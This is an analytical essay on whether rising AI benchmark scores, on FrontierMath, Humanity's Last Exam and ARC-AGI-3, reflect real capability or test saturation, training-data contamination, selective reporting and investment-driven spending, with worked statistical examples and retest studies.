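# Benchmark cycles and investment booms as explanations of apparent AI progress

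## What is in dispute, and what each explanation predicts

In July 2025 the best AI model solved 6.3% of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and most leading models scored zero (Wolf, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*, 2025). In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 97.6%, according to the company's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. By then AI models had solved every problem in the set at least once, according to an article in the Chinese technology press, 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI, the research group that runs the test, had declared it saturated, meaning that the top models score too close to the maximum for the test to distinguish between them.

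Rises like this are the most visible evidence that AI is advancing quickly, but people explain them differently. The simplest explanation is that models have become much more capable and will keep improving. Other explanations focus on testing or investment. Tests become too easy and harder ones replace them, models train on material that resembles the test, companies publish their best results, and an investment boom pays for ever more computing power.

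### What a benchmark measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* documents the current version of one benchmark, which has 43 problems, two of them public. A typical FrontierMath problem takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take days. The model receives each problem as text, can reason at length and run Python code, and must submit a short program that returns the answer. A correct answer earns one point, with no partial credit. Each attempt is limited to a million tokens, the word fragments in which a model reads and writes. Each of the 41 private problems is worth about 2.4 percentage points, so a score of 97.6% means the model solved 40.

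Scores from 2025 are not quite comparable with later ones, because Epoch AI corrected twelve Tier 4 problems and removed seven more in June 2026. A model that solves a problem correctly gets no credit if the answer key is wrong, so these repairs account for some of the rise, but not much of it. Even if all nineteen problems are excluded, the 2025 leader's three correct answers make up only about 10% of the remaining problems in the old set.

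A capability is what a model can do across a kind of task, including tasks that appear in no test. A benchmark score is a proxy for that capability. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) treats a benchmark as a task and a metric that together represent some wider phenomenon. For GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is giving short answers to the problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. The inference from score to phenomenon can fail at any step between them. Problems on AIME, a mathematics exam that bans calculators, use numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles large numbers.

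Psychologists have the same trouble measuring traits such as personality. They say a test has construct validity if it measures what its makers intend, and *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) discusses which of their frameworks AI researchers should adopt. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks and found that only 53% of the articles introducing them offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers mostly report scores as though they were capabilities. Users and policymakers want to know whether a system can do mathematics, regardless of which test it passed.

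Test scores also don't rise evenly with capability. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model a test question as most informative when its difficulty is close to what current models can do, because every strong model passes a much easier question and every model fails a much harder one. If most of a test's questions are similarly difficult, scores will stay near zero for a long time and then rise sharply as models pass that level, even if capability grows steadily.

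OpenAI reported that scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test of finding one's way in unfamiliar environments, rose from 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.9% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, it reported a rise from 60.9 to 61.2. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives the two models' scores on Epoch AI's own index as 162 and 166. Near-vertical score curves keep appearing because of the benchmark cycle, in which researchers publish a hard test, developers improve their models' scores until the top models saturate it, and a harder test replaces it.

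### Training a model and running it

A model is a large network of numerical weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes two main stages in which developers set those weights. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers refine the model on narrower material. One common method rewards the model for answers that a computer can check, which suits mathematics and programming. Most benchmarks in those fields also have checkable answers, so the training material and the test can be very similar.

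Running a trained model also takes computing power, because the network has to compute every answer. Recent models write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, and more steps often produce better answers. OpenAI charges $50 per million output tokens for Astra, so a Tier 4 attempt that hits the token limit would cost at most about $50 at the standard price. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom allowed $300 per problem on a harder set.

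A developer can raise a model's score by spending more on training, on answering each question, or on both. Training is the larger single expense. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the computing for a leading training run costs about $500 million, and they expect the next generation to need between $1 billion and $10 billion.

### Genuine and sustained

"Genuine sustained progress" contains two claims. Progress is genuine if newer models can do more than older ones, both on the tests and on other tasks. It is sustained if the gains can continue without ever-increasing spending. Benchmark wear, familiarity with the test and selective reporting all cast doubt on whether progress is genuine. An investment boom mainly casts doubt on whether it is sustained, because the money pays for larger training runs and longer reasoning, which do make models better.

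Progress can be real and still level off. In scenarios that the OECD developed for the *International AI Safety Report*, the historical parallel for stalled progress is the speed of passenger aircraft, which climbed quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Bengio and colleagues describe how AI could reach a similar plateau for financial reasons. The computing power behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If revenue disappoints, companies may cut their investment sharply, and further gains would then depend more on better methods that reach the same result with less computing.

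People confuse the two questions partly because the word "bubble" covers both. It can mean that the models are worse than advertised or that investors have overpaid, which can happen even with an excellent product. The same companies also publish the scores, use them to raise money, and spend that money on the next round of scores. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) treat capital investment as a robust signal of what the industry believes about near-term progress, but warn that markets can be irrational. Such belief is some evidence of capability, since investors have their own money at stake, but it is indirect. Enthusiasts make the opposite mistake when they point to an impressive result and assume it settles the question of cost.

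More than one explanation can be true at once. A company can train a better model at great expense, let some test material leak into the training data, and then publish the most flattering of several results. Kearns gives some statistical evidence that capability and spending are hard to separate. When standard methods from psychology are used to extract a general ability from the benchmark scores of many models, the result is largely a proxy for model size, and larger models cost more money.

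### Goodhart's law

Much of the scepticism about benchmark scores rests on Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart noticed that monetary statistics stopped behaving as before once central banks adopted them as targets. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) traces the law from that observation to this popular wording, which Goodhart credits to Marilyn Strathern (1997).

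*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) describes the mechanism for AI tests. A benchmark is valid only while performance on it correlates with the capability it is meant to measure. That correlation weakens, and the score increasingly measures tuning, when developers train on public data that includes the questions, report results selectively, or tune a model to the preferences of the people who rate it.

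Goodhart's law is a sound warning that a score may mislead, but it doesn't show that progress is unreal, because it doesn't specify how misleading the score is. The law holds whether the link between a score and what it is meant to measure has weakened slightly or almost vanished. Training itself consists of pushing a measure, the model's error on its examples, as low as possible, so if Goodhart's law had no limits, no trained model could ever be useful.

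Mathematical work on the law supports the same conclusion. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the true goal, particularly on how often that gap is extremely large. Where extreme gaps are common enough, pushing the measure further becomes useless for the goal (the weak form of the law) or harms it (the strong form). In one well-known case, however, optimising for a benchmark brought wider gains. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (2025) points out that networks optimised for ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into categories, also brought some of the largest advances in predicting brain activity and behaviour, which ImageNet does not score. Only measurement can settle whether today's language benchmarks resemble ImageNet or Goodhart's monetary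 targets.

### The score trend as a sum

To measure the distortion, it helps to write the change in a score between two models as a sum:

**change in score = change in capability + familiarity gain + selection of what is reported + extra spending per answer**

Familiarity is the part of the gain that disappears on new questions of the same kind. Selection is the part that disappears when an outsider chooses the tests, settings and model versions in advance. Extra spending is the part that disappears when both models get the same budget per answer. Capability is the part that remains after all three checks.

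Esposito and Zhang use a similar but simpler formula, in which a score equals true quality, plus a systematic bias, plus random noise that grows as the test loses validity. Their bias term combines leaked questions and deliberate optimisation, which the four-part sum separates. The four-part sum omits noise, which matters on small tests. In two runs described in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, GPT-5 Pro scored 13% each time but solved partly different problems, for a combined 17%.

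OpenAI's results on ExploitBench, where a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks, illustrate the other terms. Astra scored 100% and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5%. OpenAI was concerned that the models had already been exposed to those flaws, so it built a second version from flaws dated June to August 2026, on which Astra scored 39.0% and GPT-5.6 Sol 5.5%. Astra's drop is a strong reason to distrust its original score, though the new flaws may be harder. But its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol grew from 21.5 points to 33.5. Familiarity that raises both scores equally doesn't change the gap between them, and the 100% ceiling had hidden some of Astra's lead on the first version.

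One reason to suspect FrontierMath scores in particular is that OpenAI paid for the benchmark's development and could see 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that an earlier OpenAI model solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of the others. With so few problems the difference is not statistically significant, but it is the opposite of what we would expect from a leak.

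Selection is easiest to see on ARC-AGI-3. The news site EconoTimes (2026) reports that the foundation behind the test recorded 62.7% for Astra with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with an alternative set-up. OpenAI put the higher figure in its announcement. It says the alternative set-up changes two settings to match real use more closely and does not target the test. If that is right, some of the 37-point gap is capability that testing with the standard software missed, and the size of the selection term depends on which set-up is used as the reference.

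Results from SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code, can be used to estimate how much of an apparent gain comes from using more attempts per answer. Astra solved 88.0% of tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. Comparing Sol's single attempt with Astra's four would give an apparent gain of 43.3 points. If the model is changed first and attempts are added second, the better model accounts for 32.1 points and the extra attempts for 11.2. In the opposite order, the split is 30.5 and 12.8. The split depends on the order because the two effects are not independent. The difference is small here, but it can be large where a stronger model makes much better use of extra attempts or longer reasoning.

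A deeper overlap arises from money spent before the test. A bigger training budget raises capability itself, so its effect belongs in the first term of the sum and counts as a genuine gain under every check. Judging whether progress can last requires dividing that term again, into spending-driven gains, which come from using more computing power, and efficiency gains, which come from using it better.

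### Six observations that could tell the explanations apart

The explanations predict different things once attention moves away from the headline score.

| Observation | Genuine, sustained progress | Benchmark wear and familiarity | Selective reporting | Investment boom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on new questions | Rise about as much as on old ones | Rise much less | Rise, but less on tests the company left out | Rise about as much as on old ones |
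| Scores from independent testers | Match the company's | Match on the old questions, fall short on new ones | Fall short of the company's | Match only if the tester spends as much |
| Performance at fixed cost | Rises steadily | Rises on familiar tests only | Rises less than headline scores | Rises slowly or not at all |
| Results in real work | Improve, perhaps with a delay | Barely improve | Improve less than announcements suggest | Improve where users can afford it |
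| Success on tasks fixed in advance | Grows with each generation on the same budget | Stays low | Lower than announced successes suggest | Grows mainly with the budget |
| Progress after funding falls | Continues, perhaps more slowly | Scores on public tests keep rising | Published results keep looking good | Slows sharply |

New questions are the natural check on familiarity, but they cannot separate a boom from lasting progress, because a model that cost ten times as much to train may well do better on new questions too. Wear alone is harder to detect. New questions at the old level of difficulty will show the same sudden jump in scores, so measuring how far capability has moved takes questions across a wide range of difficulty. Independent testers catch selective reporting far better than they catch familiarity, since rerunning a leaked test gives the same inflated score.

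A boom and sustained progress predict different trends in performance at fixed cost, but distillation complicates the comparison. In distillation, developers train a small, cheap model on the answers of a large one, which can make the small model much better. Somebody has to pay for the large model first, and Bengio and colleagues note that distillation cannot directly push the frontier forward. A falling price per answer may therefore still depend on rising spending elsewhere.

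Results in real work are closest to what most people mean by progress, but disappointing ones are hard to interpret. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which systems do well in tests and worse in practice, as the explanations that compete with genuine progress would predict. But a real capability can also look like a failure for years before it is adopted. Bengio and colleagues report that medical AI systems with human-level accuracy in research often need three to five more years for approval, integration and staff training.

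Fixing tasks in advance addresses a problem that the mathematician Terence Tao identified with announced AI proofs, which is that companies report successes but not failures. Adamczewski and Bloom call such announcements "a numerator without a denominator". They selected 68 open problems, gave five AI systems the same budget for each, and reported every outcome. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and the rest scored zero. Even a low score is some evidence of ability, because no model can have memorised a solution that nobody had found. The prediction in the table, however, is about how the score changes from one generation of models to the next.

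The evidence in the last row would be the best test of the investment-boom explanation, but it would also take the longest to arrive. A fall in AI shares, like the one in autumn 2026, does not necessarily mean that spending on computing power has fallen, and companies can keep training models in data centres they have already built after new investment stops.

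## Leaderboard records: how tests are built, climbed and replaced

Most claims about the pace of AI progress are based on leaderboards, public tables that rank models by their scores on a test. Leaderboards are easy to misread because a test can distinguish between strong models for only part of the time it is in use.

### The life of a test

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how much work can go into building a test. By early 2025 leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, which left little room to tell them apart. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes the replacement that the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI organised. Nearly 1,000 specialists, drawn by co-authorship and $500,000 in prizes, wrote questions on subjects from hummingbird anatomy to Biblical Hebrew pronunciation. A question moved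 on only if several leading models failed to answer it. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. Human reviewers cut these to 2,500, which the organisers published. They kept a further private set to check whether models had merely learned the public one.

After a test is released, developers report their scores at each model launch and work to raise them. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) attributes the flattening of scores that follows both to better models and to test questions that have probably entered the training data. Researchers then write a harder test. In Epoch AI's May 2026 podcast *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, the host Anson Ho says most tests stay useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, appeared at the end of 2023 and remained difficult for models for about two years.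 Its makers had experts from different fields try one another's questions, which confirmed, for example, that the chemistry questions were hard even for physicists.

Replacement tests are getting more expensive. Esposito and Zhang argue that the price of a useful question rises ever faster as models improve, because few people can write one at the limit of what models can do. They assume this acceleration in their model and did not measure it, though Ho speaks of new tests costing millions of dollars.

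New tests also differ in kind from the old ones. In Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026), Greg Burnham, who leads the group's benchmarking, writes that the old tests were text only, were easy to grade, took an expert a few hours, and were within that expert's ability. He thinks a hard test must now lack at least one of these four properties. For example, his colleagues laid out and labelled the parts of some IKEA furniture and asked models at which step of the manual each part first appears. The best models scored about 40%. Comparing that with 40% on GPQA makes little sense, so a series of tests on which scores start low and end high does not add up to a single measure of progress.

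### Why steady improvement looks like a surge

Exam statisticians often describe the chance of a correct answer with a logistic curve. If a model has capability c and a question has difficulty d, the chance is

**p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c − d))**

A model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly when c equals d, a 12% chance when d is two units higher than c, and an 88% chance when d is two units lower. Suppose each generation of models gains two units of c. Every question on test A has difficulty 4, and every question on its successor, test B, has difficulty 8.

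| Model generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
| Score on test A | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Score on test B | 0% | 0% | 2% | 12% | 50% | 88% | 98% |

Models in this example improve at a constant rate, but the successive gains on test A are 10, 38, 38, 10, 2 and 0 points, which looks like a slow start, a breakthrough and then a halt. Test B follows the same S-shaped curve two generations later. A newspaper that covers A up to the fourth generation and B after that will report a gain of 38 points at every step from the second generation to the sixth, and this could continue indefinitely if test C and its successors were ready in time. This can happen without anyone planning it, because a test on which every model scores zero, or every model scores 98%, isn't news.

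If capability stopped growing, the scores in both rows would stop rising, so switching tests cannot make a standstill look like progress. If capability grew half as fast, the steep steps would shrink to between 15 and 23 points. But real test makers do not space their tests evenly, and scores rise faster on a test whose questions are all about equally hard than on one of mixed difficulty. Capability has no natural unit that would correct for this, so a jump of 38 points on one test may reflect less improvement than a jump of 10 on another.

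Saturation predates today's chatbots, and *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott and colleagues, 2022) found that it was already common. According to *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), that earlier literature noted that scores on popular tests rose quickly after release and then levelled off, but Ott and colleagues neither defined saturation numerically nor analysed its causes.

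### Questions chosen because models failed them

HLE's filter can make a model's score rise even if the model has not improved. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, independently on every attempt. It would fail about 700 of them on the first pass. If the test maker keeps only those, the model starts with a score of zero on the finished test. On a second run, it would answer about 210 of the 700 correctly, or 30%.

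Real models are less erratic than that. They tend to fail the same questions repeatedly, and the more they do so, the smaller the effect. Suppose the model always solves 200 of the 1,000 questions and has a 12.5% chance on each of the other 800. It still averages 30% overall and fails about 700 on the first pass, but it scores only 12.5% on average when retested on the questions it failed. A model whose results never changed would score zero on the retest.

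If the first model answers consistently, filtering out the questions it solves also distorts comparisons with other models. Suppose a rival solves 30% of the original questions too, but a set unrelated to the first model's. The rival would score 30% on the filtered test and the first model zero, so a reader of the leaderboard would think the rival was a great advance. The actual gap is smaller because developers train on much of the same text, so their models fail many of the same questions.

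On HLE the effect was small. When Phan and colleagues ran the finished test, GPT-4o scored 2.7% and o1, OpenAI's reasoning model of the time, scored 8.0%. They attribute these non-zero scores to noise in the models' answers. About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice with at least five options, so guessing on those alone would earn up to 5%. This supports their warning that small rises near zero are weak evidence of progress. Noise of this size can distort scores near zero, but it cannot explain a score of 50% or 70%.

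Other tests have used similar filters. For Adversarial NLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, writers had to find examples that a model got wrong. Google researchers built Humanity's First Exam (2026) from questions that some model had got wrong.

This kind of filter also collects faulty questions. If the answer key is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question gets through. If 5% of the 70,000 attempts at HLE involved a faulty question, nearly all of those 3,500 would have passed, making up about 27% of the 13,000 that reached the human reviewers.

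The reviewers missed some errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 published questions, accepted 668 unchanged, repaired 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the corrected test, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the wording or the answer had been wrong. If those questions account for the whole gain, they make up roughly a quarter of the test.

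Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and they used AI models' answers as one check on the answer key. Their corrections may therefore favour the answers that models tend to give, although human experts made the final decisions. Even so, faulty keys lower scores, and they lower a strong model's score more than a weak one's, because the weak model would have missed many of those questions anyway.

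### Measuring saturation

People usually judge by eye whether a test has saturated. Akhtar and colleagues call a test saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score the test allows in practice. If the scores are indistinguishable but not close to that maximum, they call the test stagnated. Stagnation can end when a new method arrives. A slide summary by Akhtar and Reuel (2026) gives the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, as an example.

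To put a number on this, they take the five best models on a test of n questions. For a model with score s, written as a fraction, they estimate the standard error, which is the variation to expect from the limited number of questions:

**SE(s) = √( s(1 − s) / n^α ), with α = 0.5**

The textbook formula has α = 1. Akhtar and colleagues chose the smaller exponent so that a few enormous tests would not dominate the results. They then divide the gap between the first and fifth models by the standard error of that gap, and turn the ratio, the normalised range R, into an index between 0 and 1:

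**R = (s₁ − s₅) / √( SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)² )**

**saturation index = e^(−R²)**

An index near 1 means that the gap between the leading models' scores is small relative to the noise. Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth 88% on 400 questions. The standard error of the gap is √((0.0736 + 0.1056) / 20), or about 0.095, so R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84. Akhtar and colleagues label anything from 0.7 to 0.9 "high". With the same two scores on 4,000 questions, the standard error falls to 0.053, R rises to 0.75 and the index drops to 0.57, which is "moderate".

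The index depends heavily on the choice of α. With the textbook value, the gap on the 400-question test is 1.89 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold for significance, and the index is only 0.03. With the other setting, the same leaderboard counts as highly saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues changed α from 0.5 to 1 on their own data, the order of the tests hardly changed (the rank correlation was 0.92), but only 18.3% of the tests stayed in the same one of five bands. The index is therefore better for ranking tests than for counting how many are saturated.

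They applied it to 60 text-based tests between 1 and 114 months old, most of them taken from developers' technical reports, and found that 29 had an index of 0.7 or more. On Math-500, a set of competition problems, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, giving an index of 0.92. LiveBench, whose makers regularly add new questions, had an index of 0.99, although its leaders scored only about 79%. By the definition, this is stagnation, because 79% is well below a perfect score. The formula measures only the first of the two conditions, so the leaders have similar scores on each of the 29 tests but have not necessarily mastered all of them.

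Akhtar and colleagues fitted a regression on many properties of tests at once and found that age and the number of questions most consistently predicted which tests wear out. The result for size partly follows from the formula for their index, which includes the number of questions. In the worked example, having ten times as many questions lowered the index even though the scores did not change. The result is therefore hardly a discovery about models, though writing longer tests is still sound advice.

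The effect of a test's age is less certain. The share of saturated tests rises from 42.9% among those under two years old to 54.5% among those over five, but this raw trend is not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that years of repeated tuning against a fixed target bring the top scores closer together, though they acknowledge that their data do not identify the cause. A simpler explanation is that older tests are easier because researchers wrote them for weaker models, so today's models would bunch at the top even if no developer had tuned for them.

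The two accounts differ on popular tests. If tuning causes saturation, these tests should saturate sooner because they attract more tuning. After adjusting for the tests' age, Akhtar and colleagues found no significant link between saturation and either citations or appearances in developers' reports. This is only weak evidence against the tuning account, because they had selected mostly widely used tests, which left little variation in popularity to compare.

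Keeping test sets private made no visible difference either. Akhtar and Reuel's summary lists private test sets among the safeguards with "no protective effect", but only 4 of the 60 tests were private, too few to support that claim. If private tests saturated at a rate of 25% and public ones at 50%, there would still be about a one-in-four chance of finding at least two of the four private tests saturated.

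### FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 to September 2026

The best score on Tier 4 was 6.3% at launch (some accounts give about 5%, a difference of less than one problem) and rose to 13% with GPT-5 Pro in autumn 2025. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 19%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the record of results on the test's first version. By May 2026 Epoch AI had measured 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro, and in September Astra scored 97.6%.

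On 13 November 2025 Epoch AI gave models ten times as many tokens per problem on the test, because they were increasingly running out. Some of the rise in scores after that change therefore came from longer reasoning. In January 2026 Epoch AI also fixed two faulty problems and adjusted earlier scores, before the larger repair in June.

Longer or repeated attempts by the older models would not have been enough, however. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pools well over a hundred runs from 2025, apparently on the benchmark's easier tiers. Repeated attempts solved fewer and fewer new problems, and 32 runs of GPT-5 turned up only one that no other run had solved. Across all runs, models had solved 57% of the problems at least once, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, and Burnham put the limit for the models of the time below 70%. Reaching 97.6%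 on the hardest tier therefore took better models, unless the newer models had somehow seen the material.

One way to check whether the final leap is only the steep part of an S-curve is to convert scores into log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). If the curve is logistic, this straightens it, so equal steps in capability give equal steps in log-odds. Tier 4 rose from −2.7 at launch to −0.5 with GPT-5.4 Pro, a gain of 2.2 in roughly eight months, and then to +3.7 with Astra, a gain of 4.2 in about half a year. Scores therefore rose faster in the second period even after the conversion.

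The repairs to the test weaken that comparison. In the extreme case, all the early successes came from the 29 problems that Epoch AI left unchanged in June. GPT-5.4 Pro's 18 correct answers would then be 62% of the sound problems, and the two gains would be about 2.6 and 3.2. The 3.2 is also sensitive to single answers, since Astra missed only one problem and a second miss would have lowered its log-odds by 0.7. The record is poor evidence of a large acceleration, but it shows no sign of a slowdown.

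FrontierMath was saturated sooner than the people closest to it expected. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* reports that they thought saturation was a year or two away when the best score was 50%, also from GPT-5.4 Pro but on the easier tiers. Before Tier 4 was saturated, Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced its successor on 1 September, the set of unsolved problems on which Astra scored only 3%. Within one month, Astra therefore scored near the top of one mathematics benchmark and near the bottom of the next, and a headline could accurately have reported either result.

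### Humanity's Last Exam, January 2025 to November 2026

Scores on HLE rose more slowly, from o1's 8.0% in early 2025 to the 74.2% that Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in its November 2026 announcement, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That is a gain of 3.5 in log-odds over 22 months, compared with 6.4 over 14 months on Tier 4. We would expect slower gains on a mixed test. HLE covers more than a hundred subjects, and its questions range from deep mathematical reasoning to obscure facts, so models do not become able to answer them all at once.

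The first and latest scores in this climb are not quite comparable, because Phan and colleagues gave the models a standard prompt, whereas Fable 5.2 had tools. Contributors had to write questions that a quick search would not answer, but they did so before the organisers put all 2,500 online. A model with web access could now come across the questions themselves, or discussions of them.

The faulty questions, by contrast, lower scores. If about a quarter of the original test is wrong, as the gains in *HLE-Verified* suggest, a model that had never seen the key could not score much above 75%, since it would match a wrong answer only by luck. Anthropic's figure would be close to that ceiling if Anthropic used the questions as first published, and a much higher score would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the key. The organisers have since issued a refined set of 1,000 questions,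 HLE-Diamond, on which the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured 68% for Claude Opus 5.5 in October 2026.

Phan and colleagues had thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. They also wrote in advance that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions with checkable answers, but would not by itself show the ability to do research independently. Critics who point to that limit now are therefore not changing the standard after the fact.

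### Saturation as success

Saturation hides progress at least as easily as the benchmark cycle exaggerates it, though sceptics tend to treat a saturated test as used up and the rush to a new one as a way to keep the excitement going. In the table of the two imaginary tests, models improve as much between the fifth and seventh generations as at any other time, but their scores on test A change by only 2 points.

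A similar pattern appeared in 2023, when Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* reported that most of the tests tracked by the university's AI Index had reached 80–90% accuracy and were improving very little each year. The best result on ImageNet, the photograph-sorting test, had improved by 0.1 points in a year. The article appeared on 3 April, less than three weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. Burnham counts GPT-4-class models as one of three jumps in ability that made a set of benchmarks obsolete, along with reasoning models and, more recently, coding agents. Anyone who relied on the old leaderboards would have thought progress was slowing.

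Akhtar and colleagues say that if a test measures a well-defined task, saturation means that models can do that task. Burnham argues that even a test that models saturate on the day of its release is useful, because it turns a vague impression of ability into a number.

His colleague Tom Adamczewski nearly had that experience with MirrorCode, in which a model must rebuild an existing program from its documentation and its behavior when run, without the source code. He meant the test to be very hard, but models solved many of the early tasks before he released it. One of the programs they rebuilt has about 16,000 lines of code, and Adamczewski guesses, very tentatively, that rebuilding it would take an experienced engineer several weeks. Developers cannot have tuned their models to an unpublished test, but they may well have trained them on the original program, since it implements a public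 standard, CommonMark.

Scores can also level off near the top because the test is flawed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, faulty checks rejected correct solutions. A rapid rise may likewise occur because the questions are similar in difficulty. The shape of a score curve is therefore weak evidence of progress by itself, and in either case the leaderboard doesn't show whether a model has learned the task or only how to pass that test.

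## Retests on new questions: how much of a score is familiarity

A retest can show whether a model has learned a task or only the questions on a particular test. Researchers give the same model new questions of the same kind and compare its two scores. If the new questions are exactly as hard as the old ones, and the model scores 80% on the old set and 70% on the new one, then 10 points of its original score came from familiarity. Most disagreements about retests are about whether the two sets are equally hard.

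Models can become familiar with a test in three ways. Their training data may contain exact copies of the questions, perhaps with the answers. It may contain close variants, such as the same puzzle with other names and numbers. Or developers may train a model on the type of question in the test, say thousands of multiple-choice science questions, without including any from the test itself. New questions remove the benefit of exact copies, less of the benefit of close variants, and hardly any of the benefit of practising the format, which stays the same.

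### The early retests

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) is the best-known retest. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new photographs by following the original recipe for ImageNet, the photograph-sorting test, and ran existing models on them. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, but the models kept nearly the same order. For each point a model had gained over its predecessors on the old photographs, it gained slightly more than a point on the new ones, so the latest models tended to drop least. If researchers had been tuning their models to the old photographs, the latest models would have been tuned the most and should have dropped furthest. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new photographs were slightly harder, despite their efforts to match the old ones.

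Researchers at Scale AI ran a similar test on language models in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024). People wrote about 1,200 new school mathematics problems, called GSM1k, without help from AI, and matched them to GSM8K in difficulty. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) puts the largest gaps between scores on the two tests at 8%. Some families of smaller models did consistently worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed almost no drop. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to have larger gaps, which suggests that the gaps came partly from memorised questions and not just from a mismatch in difficulty.

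In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied the effect of practice on the test format. They found that openly available models released after November 2023 beat older models trained with the same amount of computation by about 7 points on MMLU and 17 on GSM8K. After they trained every model on the same practice material for each test, the newer models' advantage largely disappeared.

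The newer models gained a real skill by practising school mathematics, and users benefit from it. But the older models could have had the same skill with the same practice, so the gain on these two tests is weak evidence that developers had found better ways to train models in general. The experiment compares models at equal computing power, so it doesn't measure gains from larger training runs.

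### Close variants in the training data

Developers try to remove test questions from their training data, but their filters mostly look for matching text and miss reworded questions. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how many get through. The study searched for "semantic duplicates" in all of the post-training data and 1% of the pre-training data of Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. A semantic duplicate is a training example that is enough, once a model learns to solve it, to solve the test question. Software shortlisted passages similar to the test questions, and an AI model judged whether each was a duplicate.

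Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one duplicate, as did 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces. Duplicates of MBPP problems are hardly surprising, since one of the exercises is to flatten a nested list, and any large collection of code will contain that many times. No single filter of the kind developers use removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates from the two sets.

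To see what duplicates do to scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each test in half, trained Olmo 3 on copies or variants of one half, and tested it on both halves. They also ran a related test as a control.

| Test and training material | Score before | After: half used in training | After: other half | Related test, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR (story puzzles), exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
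| MuSR, regenerated variants | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic (logic grids), exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
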